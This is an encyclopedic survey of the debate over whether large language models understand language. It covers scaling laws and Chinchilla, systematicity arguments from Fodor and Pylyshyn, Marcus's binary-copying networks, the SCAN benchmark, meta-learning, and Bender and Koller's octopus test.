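# Whether large language models have robust understanding: the critique of scaling and its track record

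## What is being disputed: language models, scaling and understanding

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on LLMs. Their developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means increasing a model's size, training data and training computation. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that these models do not reliably understand what they write about, and that making them larger would not fix this. Some critics now add that the companies developing LLMs are worth much less than investors have paid, or have misled the public.

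The argument has been hard to settle, partly because "understanding" has several meanings and partly because people on both sides run separate claims together.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

An LLM works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each with a number. The network turns each number into a vector, a list of numbers that can encode possible meanings, and then adjusts the vector based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

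In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters (the network's internal weights, often many billions of them) to raise that token's probability. The training set can be so large because nobody has to label the text. To generate text, software picks a token using the network's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again.

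A network that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question, it may produce a list of further questions, because some documents continue that way. Developers therefore train it further. In instruction tuning, they use examples of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both methods change the weights that pretraining set, as Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, so the result is not an unchanged text predictor with a removable filter on top. Reasoning models undergo another kind of reinforcement learning, which trains them to work through intermediate steps before they answer. With this training, companies began to scale something other than pretraining.

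In the products customers use, companies also connect the model to search engines, databases and programs that run code, and feed the results back in as new input. Lin grants that "just autocomplete" describes the pretraining objective, but thinks it is a misleading description of the deployed system. This distinction matters when judging the critics' record, because a claim about networks that only predict text can be correct but not apply to a product that people call by the same name.

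### What the scaling law predicts

The score in pretraining is called the loss. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

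L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E, which came out at 1.69, is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the loss added because a network with N parameters falls short of that ideal predictor even when perfectly trained. The fit gave A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
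- B/D^β is the loss added because training stops after a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The fit gave B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The team, at DeepMind, concluded that the large models of the day had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To check this, it trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is optimal only for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

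Putting Chinchilla's own size and data into the formula, and then increasing both, gives the following.

| | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 1.69 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

A tenfold increase in both model size (N) and training data (D) divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The loss drops by 0.12, roughly 6%. Training computation is approximately 6 × N × D, so this increase requires a hundred times as much computation. The geometric average of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. The ideal predictor would reach about 18%.

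Each such step removes about half of the loss that is still avoidable. The formula supports both the optimist's point that the improvement is steady enough to plan a budget around and the sceptic's point that every halving costs a hundred times more than the last.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and found that the published constants fit them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had introduced a bias. With the corrected constants, the tenfold step lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89, towards a floor of 1.82. The gain is smaller than with the published constants, but the curve has the same shape. Both calculations extrapolate well beyond the models used in the fit.

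The loss does not measure understanding. It is an average over ordinary text, so a drop of 0.12 could come from better reasoning or from better recall of phrases and names. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla and Gopher on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a separate text collection, and its MMLU average was more than seven points higher, at 67.5%. Yet it scored lower than Gopher in college mathematics (32% to 37%) and formal logic (33.3% to 35.7%). Those subjects have only about a hundred questions each, so the dips may be noise, but the scores show no sign of a general gain in reasoning. The formula also describes loss only on text of the same kind as the training text, while the critics mostly object to how models handle material unlike it.

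A high test score can mislead in the same way. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which a system reads a short argument, for example that felons should be allowed to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The system then chooses which of two statements fits the argument: that grand theft auto is a felony, or that it is not. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to give away the answer. When they altered the questions to remove this clue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Relying on such clues is called shortcut learning.

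A network trained on prediction may still have learned more than shortcuts. Keller and Eisenmann compare the training objective with evolution, which selects for little more than survival and reproduction yet has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. A simple objective can produce complex mechanisms if they help achieve it. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happened in a given model.

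### What would count as understanding

Philosophers and psychologists have no agreed definition of understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), sort the proposed definitions into two main families. Ability-based accounts define understanding something as performing well with it, while model-based accounts define it as having the right internal representations or algorithms. Either kind can add conditions, such as conscious experience or a causal connection to the thing understood.

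They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and answers 83% of a test correctly. EQUATION computes half of g times t squared, ignoring air resistance, and answers 76% correctly. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who cares about internal structure will prefer EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance. The ability-based view can also favour EQUATION if the test includes times missing from the table, since LOOK-UP has no entry for them.

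Robust understanding, the standard that matters most in this dispute, is competence that survives changes of wording, setting and difficulty that leave the underlying problem the same. Multiplication is a clear test because the same rule applies to short and long numbers. In *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM*, Marcus (2023) discussed a model that still got many long multiplications wrong after its developers had trained it on 50 million arithmetic records. He wrote that 70% accuracy would be great for free throws but is terrible for multiplication. The example shows that the model was unreliable, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacked the rule, since people who know the rule also make mistakes when they multiply five-digit numbers without paper.

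This standard does not address some objections. Mitchell and Krakauer report the argument that an LLM can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. If understanding requires the sensation, rewording the questions cannot test for understanding.

Most of the failures critics cite involve distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. Marcus described an example in an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*. In the 1990s he trained simple networks to output the same number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place. A shift is much harder to detect with an LLM, because the training text covers so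 much and companies rarely publish it.

A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change, which a system uses to predict or act. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write it as p(s′, o′, r | s, a), the probability of the next state s′, next observation o′ and reward r, given the present state s and an action a. They hold that LLMs generally lack a lasting representation of this kind because they work on text rather than the physical world. Other researchers have looked inside language models for world models of board games and street maps, with mixed results.

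There are accordingly two sorts of evidence, what a model does and what researchers find inside it.

Behaviour is the more direct evidence of competence, but tests cover a finite number of cases. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a domain as being able to answer its questions satisfactorily, and acknowledges that nobody can ask them all. A random sample can still be used to bound the error rate. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen questions without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below 1%. This bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way, so it no longer holds if the distribution of questions changes.

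Failures also need careful interpretation. Keller and Eisenmann object to treating cognition as all or nothing, so that one failed task proves a capacity absent. That seems right about whether a model understands anything at all. It is a weaker defence of robust understanding, because failing when a tester harmlessly rewords a problem is a failure of robustness.

Examining a model's internal activity can show whether it retrieved a stored answer or computed one, even when the output is identical. Keller and Eisenmann describe work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate step for Texas before the one for Austin. But such tracing works only for some prompts, and finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it well. In another experiment Keller and Eisenmann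 review, a simple classifier reading the internal activity of a small Llama model told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, yet models can still output falsehoods. Chen and colleagues compare this to a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and few people would say that such a person understands the law.

The two sorts of evidence can also support a view in between. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep learning systems often have internal models that track real regularities and support reliable prediction, but that these models are only weakly unified. He calls this "fractured" understanding.

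### Four claims, and who makes them

The critics' case contains four claims that can be true or false separately:

- Present models lack robust understanding.
- Scaling alone will not supply it.
- Progress is about to stall.
- The companies are overvalued or deceptive.

The claim about present models needs a fresh test whenever a new model comes out. The claim about scaling disputes the pure scaling view, which holds that scaling next-token training, with no new kind of method, is enough to reach human-level general intelligence. Some people did hold this view, and Mitchell and Krakauer recorded its slogan, "Scale is all you need", in 2022. It has become hard to test, because the performance of a larger model that also has reasoning training and tools doesn't show what scaling alone can do. The predicted stall is a forecast that events can refute. The last item on the list combines two accusations,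 overvaluation, which depends on prices and profits, and deception, which requires evidence of what executives knew and said.

*The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) allows that the models may be improving, but argues that they may still not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. Marcus reasons that because the companies use similar methods and similar data, none can keep a technical lead, and competition drives prices down. If he is right, the companies are overvalued even if the models keep improving, so a fall in share prices would not show that progress had stopped.

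The best-known critics make different selections from the list.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, offers the narrowest critique. She and David Krakauer wrote in 2022 that LLMs lacked the causal, concept-based models that people rely on, but left open whether larger systems would form them.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, claims that present models lack this understanding and that scaling them will not supply it. Mitchell and Krakauer quote an essay he wrote with Jacob Browning: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". He proposes a different design, built around a world model that predicts the results of actions, so he does not expect AI as a whole to stall.

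François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, has made the same two claims about models that only predict text. He bases them on his view that skill at familiar tasks differs from the ability to learn new ones.

Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, argues that training on text teaches a system the form of language without its meaning. This is the strongest version of the claim about understanding, and it directly implies that scaling is not enough. She also accuses the companies of hype, which is a version of the charge of deception. She co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". Lin notes that the paper was also about where training data comes from and the harm that synthetic text can do.

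Ed Zitron, who runs a public-relations firm and writes a newsletter about the technology industry, argues mainly from company finances. He claims that AI companies are overvalued and mislead investors, and that the technology has little room left to improve.

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has made all four claims. In the interview with Leah Hoffmann, he said that LLMs have no real representation of what a man or a boat is, and that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. He favors neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In Fortune (2025), he took remarks by industry leaders in late 2024 as the first signs that pure scaling might be reaching its limits. By November 2026 he thought the AI bubble was bursting, and admitted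 that the high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

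## 1988 to 2019: the argument that neural networks fail outside their training data

The critique of LLMs grew out of a dispute among cognitive scientists in the 1980s over whether neural networks could explain the human mind. Connectionists, who thought they could, trained small networks on tasks such as forming the past tense of English verbs, and many hoped to show that the mind does such tasks without rules or symbols. Their opponents thought the mind works more like a computer program, which stores structured symbols and applies rules to them.

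### Systematicity

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the opponents' best-known argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. It concerns systematicity, the fact that anyone who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might understand only one of them, because they could have learned one page without learning the next.

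Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that sentences and thoughts have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and English allows a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase in that order, then anyone who has mastered the pattern can understand both sentences. Reasoning works the same way. People who infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" will also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed, one node could stand for the whole shorter statement and an unrelated node for the whole longer one. An engineer could therefore build a network that drew one inference and not the other. People don't have such gaps, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought.

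Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. Engineers can build an ordinary computer out of network units, and the two were happy to regard a network as the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs. They objected that connectionism gave no reason why minds should always be systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could use this language by storing a list of all four sentences, but the list would not explain why every speaker has exactly those four. A rule for combining two names with a relation would explain it.

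Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that symbolic systems can have gaps too, if someone does the extra work of adding a rule that forbids a combination. Paul Smolensky, one of the main defenders of connectionism, accepted that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes ingenuity to achieve in networks. He proposed networks that combine a vector for a role, such as the person who loves, with a vector for whoever fills it.

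### Copying binary numbers

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about what a network's design permits, while *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) examined what networks learn from examples. It used the number-copying experiment described earlier, with a network of ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. When Marcus trained the network on all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers, it learned the task. When he trained it only on the even numbers and then gave it 1111111111, it returned 1111111110. He tried other learning rates, more hidden units, more layers and different orders of examples, and the network still failed.

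A smaller version appears in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001):

| | Input | Correct output | Target for third output unit | Target for last output unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 1010 | 1010 | 1 | 0 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 | 1 | 0 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| Test | 1111 | 1111, if the rule is "copy" | 1 | 1 |

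The network generally answers 1110. The reason lies in back-propagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. After each example, it changes the weight of every connection that runs from a hidden unit to an output unit by this amount:

change in weight = r × (t − o) × o × (1 − o) × a

- r is the learning rate, a small constant.
- t is the target for the output unit, here 0 or 1.
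- o is the output unit's actual activation, which lies between 0 and 1.
- a is the activation of the hidden unit.

Suppose that r is 0.1, a hidden unit has an activation of 0.8, and every output unit starts at 0.5. On the example 1010, the third output unit has a target of 1, so the weight of its connection from the hidden unit changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or +0.01. On 0100 the target is 0, and with the same activations the weight changes by −0.01. Over many examples, the third unit's connections from hidden units that are active when it should output 1 become stronger, and its other connections become weaker.

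The last output unit has a target of 0 in every training example, so t − o is always negative and each update lowers the weights from whichever hidden units are active. The unit's output falls towards 0 whatever the input. The update formula for its weights does not include the targets or errors of the other three units, so it does not use the evidence that they are copying their digits. Marcus called this output independence.

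A similar problem occurs at the input end. During training, each weight leading out of an input unit changes in proportion to that unit's activation. The last input unit was at 0 throughout training, so its weights kept their random initial values. When the tester switches it on, it sends an arbitrary signal to the hidden units.

Part of this argument is strictly mathematical, since a weight cannot change if every update to it is multiplied by zero. The rest relies on simulation. The output units share the hidden units, so training the first three outputs affects what the fourth one receives. Marcus argued that this indirect influence is not enough, because each output unit must still learn separately how to use the hidden units' signals, and his simulations supported him.

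The network's answer is also reasonable. The last digit was never 1 in the training examples, so they fit both "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0". Marcus accepted this, but argued that people choose "copy the number", so a network that doesn't is a poor model of people. His only evidence on this puzzle came from asking adults informally. He had better evidence from infants. He and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", then played them new syllables. The infants looked longer towards the speaker when the new syllables broke the pattern, as in "wo fe fe", so they had learned something that did not depend on the syllables themselves.

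Adults bring years of experience with digits to the puzzle. To test whether this experience explained the difference, Marcus first trained a network to copy all numbers, both odd and even. He then trained it to reverse the order of the digits, using only even numbers. It did not reverse odd numbers correctly, although the copying task had given it plenty of practice with a final 1.

Marcus found the same limit in a network that predicted the next word of a sentence, of the kind the psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman had made popular. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", the network did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Each word had its own unit, so training on 999 words would not have helped with the thousandth. Elman replied with a case in which his network did generalise. According to *Relations between Variables*, that case lay inside the training space.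 Marcus counts any new combination of features that each appeared in training as part of that space, and he had never denied that networks can generalise there.

### Variables and rules

*The Algebraic Mind* connects these failures to the idea of a variable. Someone who reads the table above and thinks "the output is the same as the input" has formed the rule f(x) = x. That rule gives 1111 for the input 1111, whether or not 1111 has come up before. Marcus focused on rules that apply to every member of a class and give each one a different result, such as copying a number or adding "-ing" to a verb. Memorizing examples doesn't help with these rules, because every new input requires a new output.

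Marcus claimed that back-propagation does not find the right weights when each digit has its own connections and the training examples leave one digit out. He did not claim that neural networks cannot represent rules, although readers sometimes think he did. The four-digit network would copy perfectly if someone set its weights by hand. A network with one input unit, whose activation can be any number, connected to one output unit with a weight of 1 also copies every number. So does a device that passes the digits one at a time through the same connection.

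Marcus regarded the designs that worked as symbol systems built out of network parts. He proposed testing this by comparing the network's intermediate states, as well as its answers, with those of the symbolic program. Without such a test, his view could seem impossible to refute, since anyone can describe a network that generalises as having rules inside it. The result matters a great deal for a theory of the mind, but less to a company that only wants a network to copy odd numbers.

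Marcus also did not think that people always follow general rules. The same chapter describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered the feedback people received while pointing at targets with a computer mouse. People adjusted their aim mainly near the places where they had received the altered feedback, and less elsewhere. Marcus thought a network that generalises only locally might be the better model for skills like this.

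### From models of the mind to deep learning

By 2012 researchers were training much larger networks with many layers, an approach called deep learning, and the press was paying attention. Marcus wrote in the New Yorker that year that deep learning was a better ladder, "but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He quoted the line again in *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*, a set of slides from 2023, with AGI as the moon. The remark is an early form of the claim that scaling alone is not enough, though it contains no prediction that anyone could check by a particular date.

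Marcus gave a fuller list of objections in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) summarises them and likens the article to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of an earlier generation of AI. Marcus wrote that deep learning needed far more data than people do, and that what it learned transferred poorly even to slightly different situations. He argued that it had no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, struggled with open-ended inference and could not inherently tell causation from correlation. He also complained that researchers were reluctant to build in prior knowledge, even knowledge as well established as physics, and that the networks were hard to inspect, hard to engineer with and dependent on a fairly stable world.

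Marcus qualified most of these points with the words "thus far". They described the methods of 2018, so a later system could overcome some of these limits without showing that he had been wrong at the time. The point about transfer was closest to his work in the 1990s, and other researchers were already measuring transfer.

### SCAN

The psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni invented a small command language called SCAN to test systematicity in newer networks. It has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each of which translates into one sequence of actions. For instance, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, where LTURN is a left turn. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), they trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and split the commands between training and testing in three ways. They ran one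 of these, the new-verb test, twice with different verbs.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Longer sequences | Commands that take up to 22 actions | Commands that take 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, plus commands using the other verbs | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
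| New verb, "jump" | "Jump" by itself, plus commands using the other verbs | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random split shows that the networks did more than memorise. One of them, trained on only 4% of the commands, got about 93% of the new ones right. But the networks could not carry out "jump twice", even though their training had included "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice".

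Lake and Baroni attributed the difference between the two verbs to where their actions appeared in training. The action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks were trained to produce it in many contexts. JUMP occurred only as the response to "jump" by itself, much as the last digit in Marcus's experiment was always 0 in training. Inside the network, the vectors for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The closest match for "jump" was "run", with a similarity of only 0.15.

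Lake and Baroni recognised that the networks may have had too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. When they added eight longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. So the networks could generalise, but they improved gradually with more examples, whereas a person who had grasped the rule would need no more. Oddly, one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

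The team also tested the idea on English-to-French translation. They added the sentence "I am daxy" 1,000 times to the training data, with an invented French equivalent, and tested eight new sentences such as "you are not daxy". The network translated one of them correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

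*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response from other researchers, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake, Baroni and a colleague tested new arrangements, such as "jump around right", of words that had already appeared in combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more systematic behaviour but still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. A later test of convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, found that they generalised better but made unsystematic errors.

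### Training a network to be systematic

In the SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested exposing a network to many different learning problems governed by similar rules. They tried this themselves, and in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) they said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

They used a transformer, the kind of network inside LLMs, and trained it on a long series of tiny invented languages. In one language "fep" might stand for a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the preceding disc three times", so "fep blicket" would mean three red discs. For each language, the network received, in a single input, some worked examples and a new phrase to interpret. Because the meanings changed from one language to the next, memorising them was useless, and training rewarded a general procedure for working out meanings from examples.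 The researchers kept the weights fixed during testing.

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of puzzle, with 14 examples and 10 new phrases. The people gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. The figures are close partly because the researchers had deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into the network's training answers, at about the rate people made them. When the researchers took the network's most probable answers instead of sampling from its possible answers, the best training run got everything right. The human score also gives some support to an old objection to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, that people follow rules less consistently than it suggests.

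A related training method brought the error rate below 1% on SCAN's tests of new words and word combinations, including the "jump" test that the recurrent networks had failed, but this result does not cover new sentence structures. Devitt wrote in a New York University press release that people and the new network both did better on the puzzles than ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading LLMs of the time.

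Goodale and Mascarenhas replied that the challenge remains unmet. They repeated that systematic behavior does not explain why minds are systematic, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question. That is a fair reading of the 1988 paper, but it does not show how reliable an AI system will be.

Their experiments bear more directly on reliability. Every training language had exactly four words for discs and three words for operations, and no operation produced more than eight discs. The training could therefore include "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in training, and that it was unsystematic even on many problems of the trained kind, though Lake and Baroni had reported that their best run could infer some rules absent from training. Lake and Baroni's method seems to have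 moved the problem from words to rules, because the network had trained on many vocabularies and handled new words much better than new kinds of rule.

### How far this applies to LLMs

Marcus's 1998 result holds for the networks he studied, in which each input and output has separately trained weights. Adding layers does not help these networks, and neither does adding examples that leave out the same feature.

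A transformer does not fit this description because it applies the same weights at every position in a text, so learning from an error at one position changes how it handles all the others. The device that copied digits one at a time through a single connection avoided Marcus's problem in a similar way. Lake and Baroni count this weight sharing among the innovations that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not foresee. New words are also less of an obstacle, because an LLM receives a word like "blicket" as a few shorter tokens that will normally have appeared many times in its training text.

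The experiment on reversing digits is harder to dismiss, because the digits were familiar and only their use in a new task was unfamiliar. People constantly ask LLMs to do unfamiliar things with familiar words, and even a training set containing nearly everything people have written cannot include every such request. But the 1998 equations do not predict how a transformer will respond, because they describe a different arrangement of weights.

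Marcus nevertheless sees the same weakness in both. In the interview with Hoffmann, he contrasted the abstract meaning of "even number" with a list of all the even numbers, and said that neural networks work with the list and never get the meaning. For LLMs this is an inference from similar-looking failures, and no one has derived it from how they learn. The claim is also hard to check, because a long enough list, like a much larger version of the LOOK-UP table, can answer ordinary questions the same way a rule does. Researchers later began changing the details of familiar problems to tell a list from a rule.

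## 2020 to 2022: GPT-3 and the first claims that larger models would not understand

OpenAI released GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in 2020. Both wrote fluent English on almost any subject. Critics could no longer point to networks that failed to copy a digit, so they turned to other arguments. In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that text does not contain what a system would need to learn meaning. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued from the mistakes the models made.

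### The octopus test

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

- E is the set of expressions in a language.
- I is the set of intents, the things outside language that speakers want to get across.
- M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i.

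Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as working out what the speaker intends by it. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has to connect the words to a window and to what the speaker wants done with it. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contains many expressions but none of the intents behind them, so they conclude that it cannot learn which intent goes with which expression. They argue that more text does not help, because it only adds more expressions.

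They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

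O can manage small talk, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it can notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails. B often answered those with "Cool idea, great job!", so O can send the same reply. A may be satisfied, but only because A gives the reply its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot help, because it does not know what sticks and bears are. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

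Bender and Koller claimed that a system trained only on form will eventually give answers that reveal its lack of understanding. Experiments can test this claim, which differs from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following rule books, without understanding a word. As an easy example, they gave the prompt "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 could not complete and which they argued was beyond any pure language model. By the time their paper appeared in July 2020, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could do some three-digit arithmetic.

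### Replies to the octopus

The debate began before the paper, and *To Dissect an Octopus* traces it to a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018.

One reply is to dispute the definition of meaning. According to inferential-role theories in philosophy, a word's meaning lies largely in the inferences people can draw with it. Someone who grasps "three" can infer that three things are more than two, and that adding five gives eight. Text is full of such inferences, so a system could learn this kind of meaning without contact with the things that words name. The theory suits number and logical words, which may be why the prediction about sums failed. It suits "coconut" less well, since two people could draw the same inferences about coconuts while only one could pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit. Bender and Koller answer that relations among words, however deep, leave out the purpose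 of language, which is to convey intents.

Another reply is to accept the definition but argue that patterns in text carry information about the world, because people write about what they have seen and done. GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", although nobody had given it a database of cities and languages. Bender and Koller grant that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning.

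Bender and Koller had also argued that a model trained only on Java code could not learn to run it, because the code comes without inputs and outputs. Colleagues pointed out that programmers publish unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a system could learn from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems too strong, because a model that predicts the text of a unit test already lowers its loss by working out the right output.

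The octopus also has less to learn from than an LLM. It overheard two people who had little reason to explain ropes to each other, whereas developers train LLMs on encyclopedias, manuals and stories about bears. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant because people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can generalise without understanding in their sense. Even Lake and Baroni's small networks carried out most new commands that resembled the ones in their training data.

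Bender and Koller also cite research on children, including a report that Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it. This suggests that children need to interact with other people to learn a language. It is weak evidence about machines, because LLMs do learn at least the form of German from text alone.

Bender and Koller's octopus argument applies to systems trained on text alone. They accept that a system might learn meaning from text combined with photographs, records of interaction or other evidence of what speakers intend. Developers now train leading models on images, human ratings and the results of running code as well as on text, so the argument does not show that these models fail to learn meaning.

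### Stochastic parrots

Bender developed her criticism in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They called a language model a stochastic parrot because, in their view, it strings together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance, as when software picks the next token.

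Much of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about problems other than understanding: the energy large models use, the prejudice in unchecked and undocumented training text, and the harm that follows when readers assume that someone meant what a model wrote. Those concerns still apply to a model that solves hard problems, though "parrot" describes such a model less well. The paper reports no new experiment on understanding and relies on the octopus paper for that point. It does not claim that models can only copy whole sentences, predict that progress would stop, or list tasks that larger models would never manage. "Stochastic parrot" has since become a general put-down for LLMs, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has used it ironically.

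### The argument from errors

In January 2020 the online magazine The Gradient published Marcus's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which blamed GPT-2's failures on its design rather than on the limits of learning from text. Marcus called it absurd to excuse the model on the grounds that it had never seen images. He gave the example of the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", which describes a sad scene without any pictures. The example is not decisive, since the story's readers have already seen babies and shoes. GPT-2 has almost nothing built in about grammar, objects, space or time, so Marcus treated it as a test of the view, associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience.

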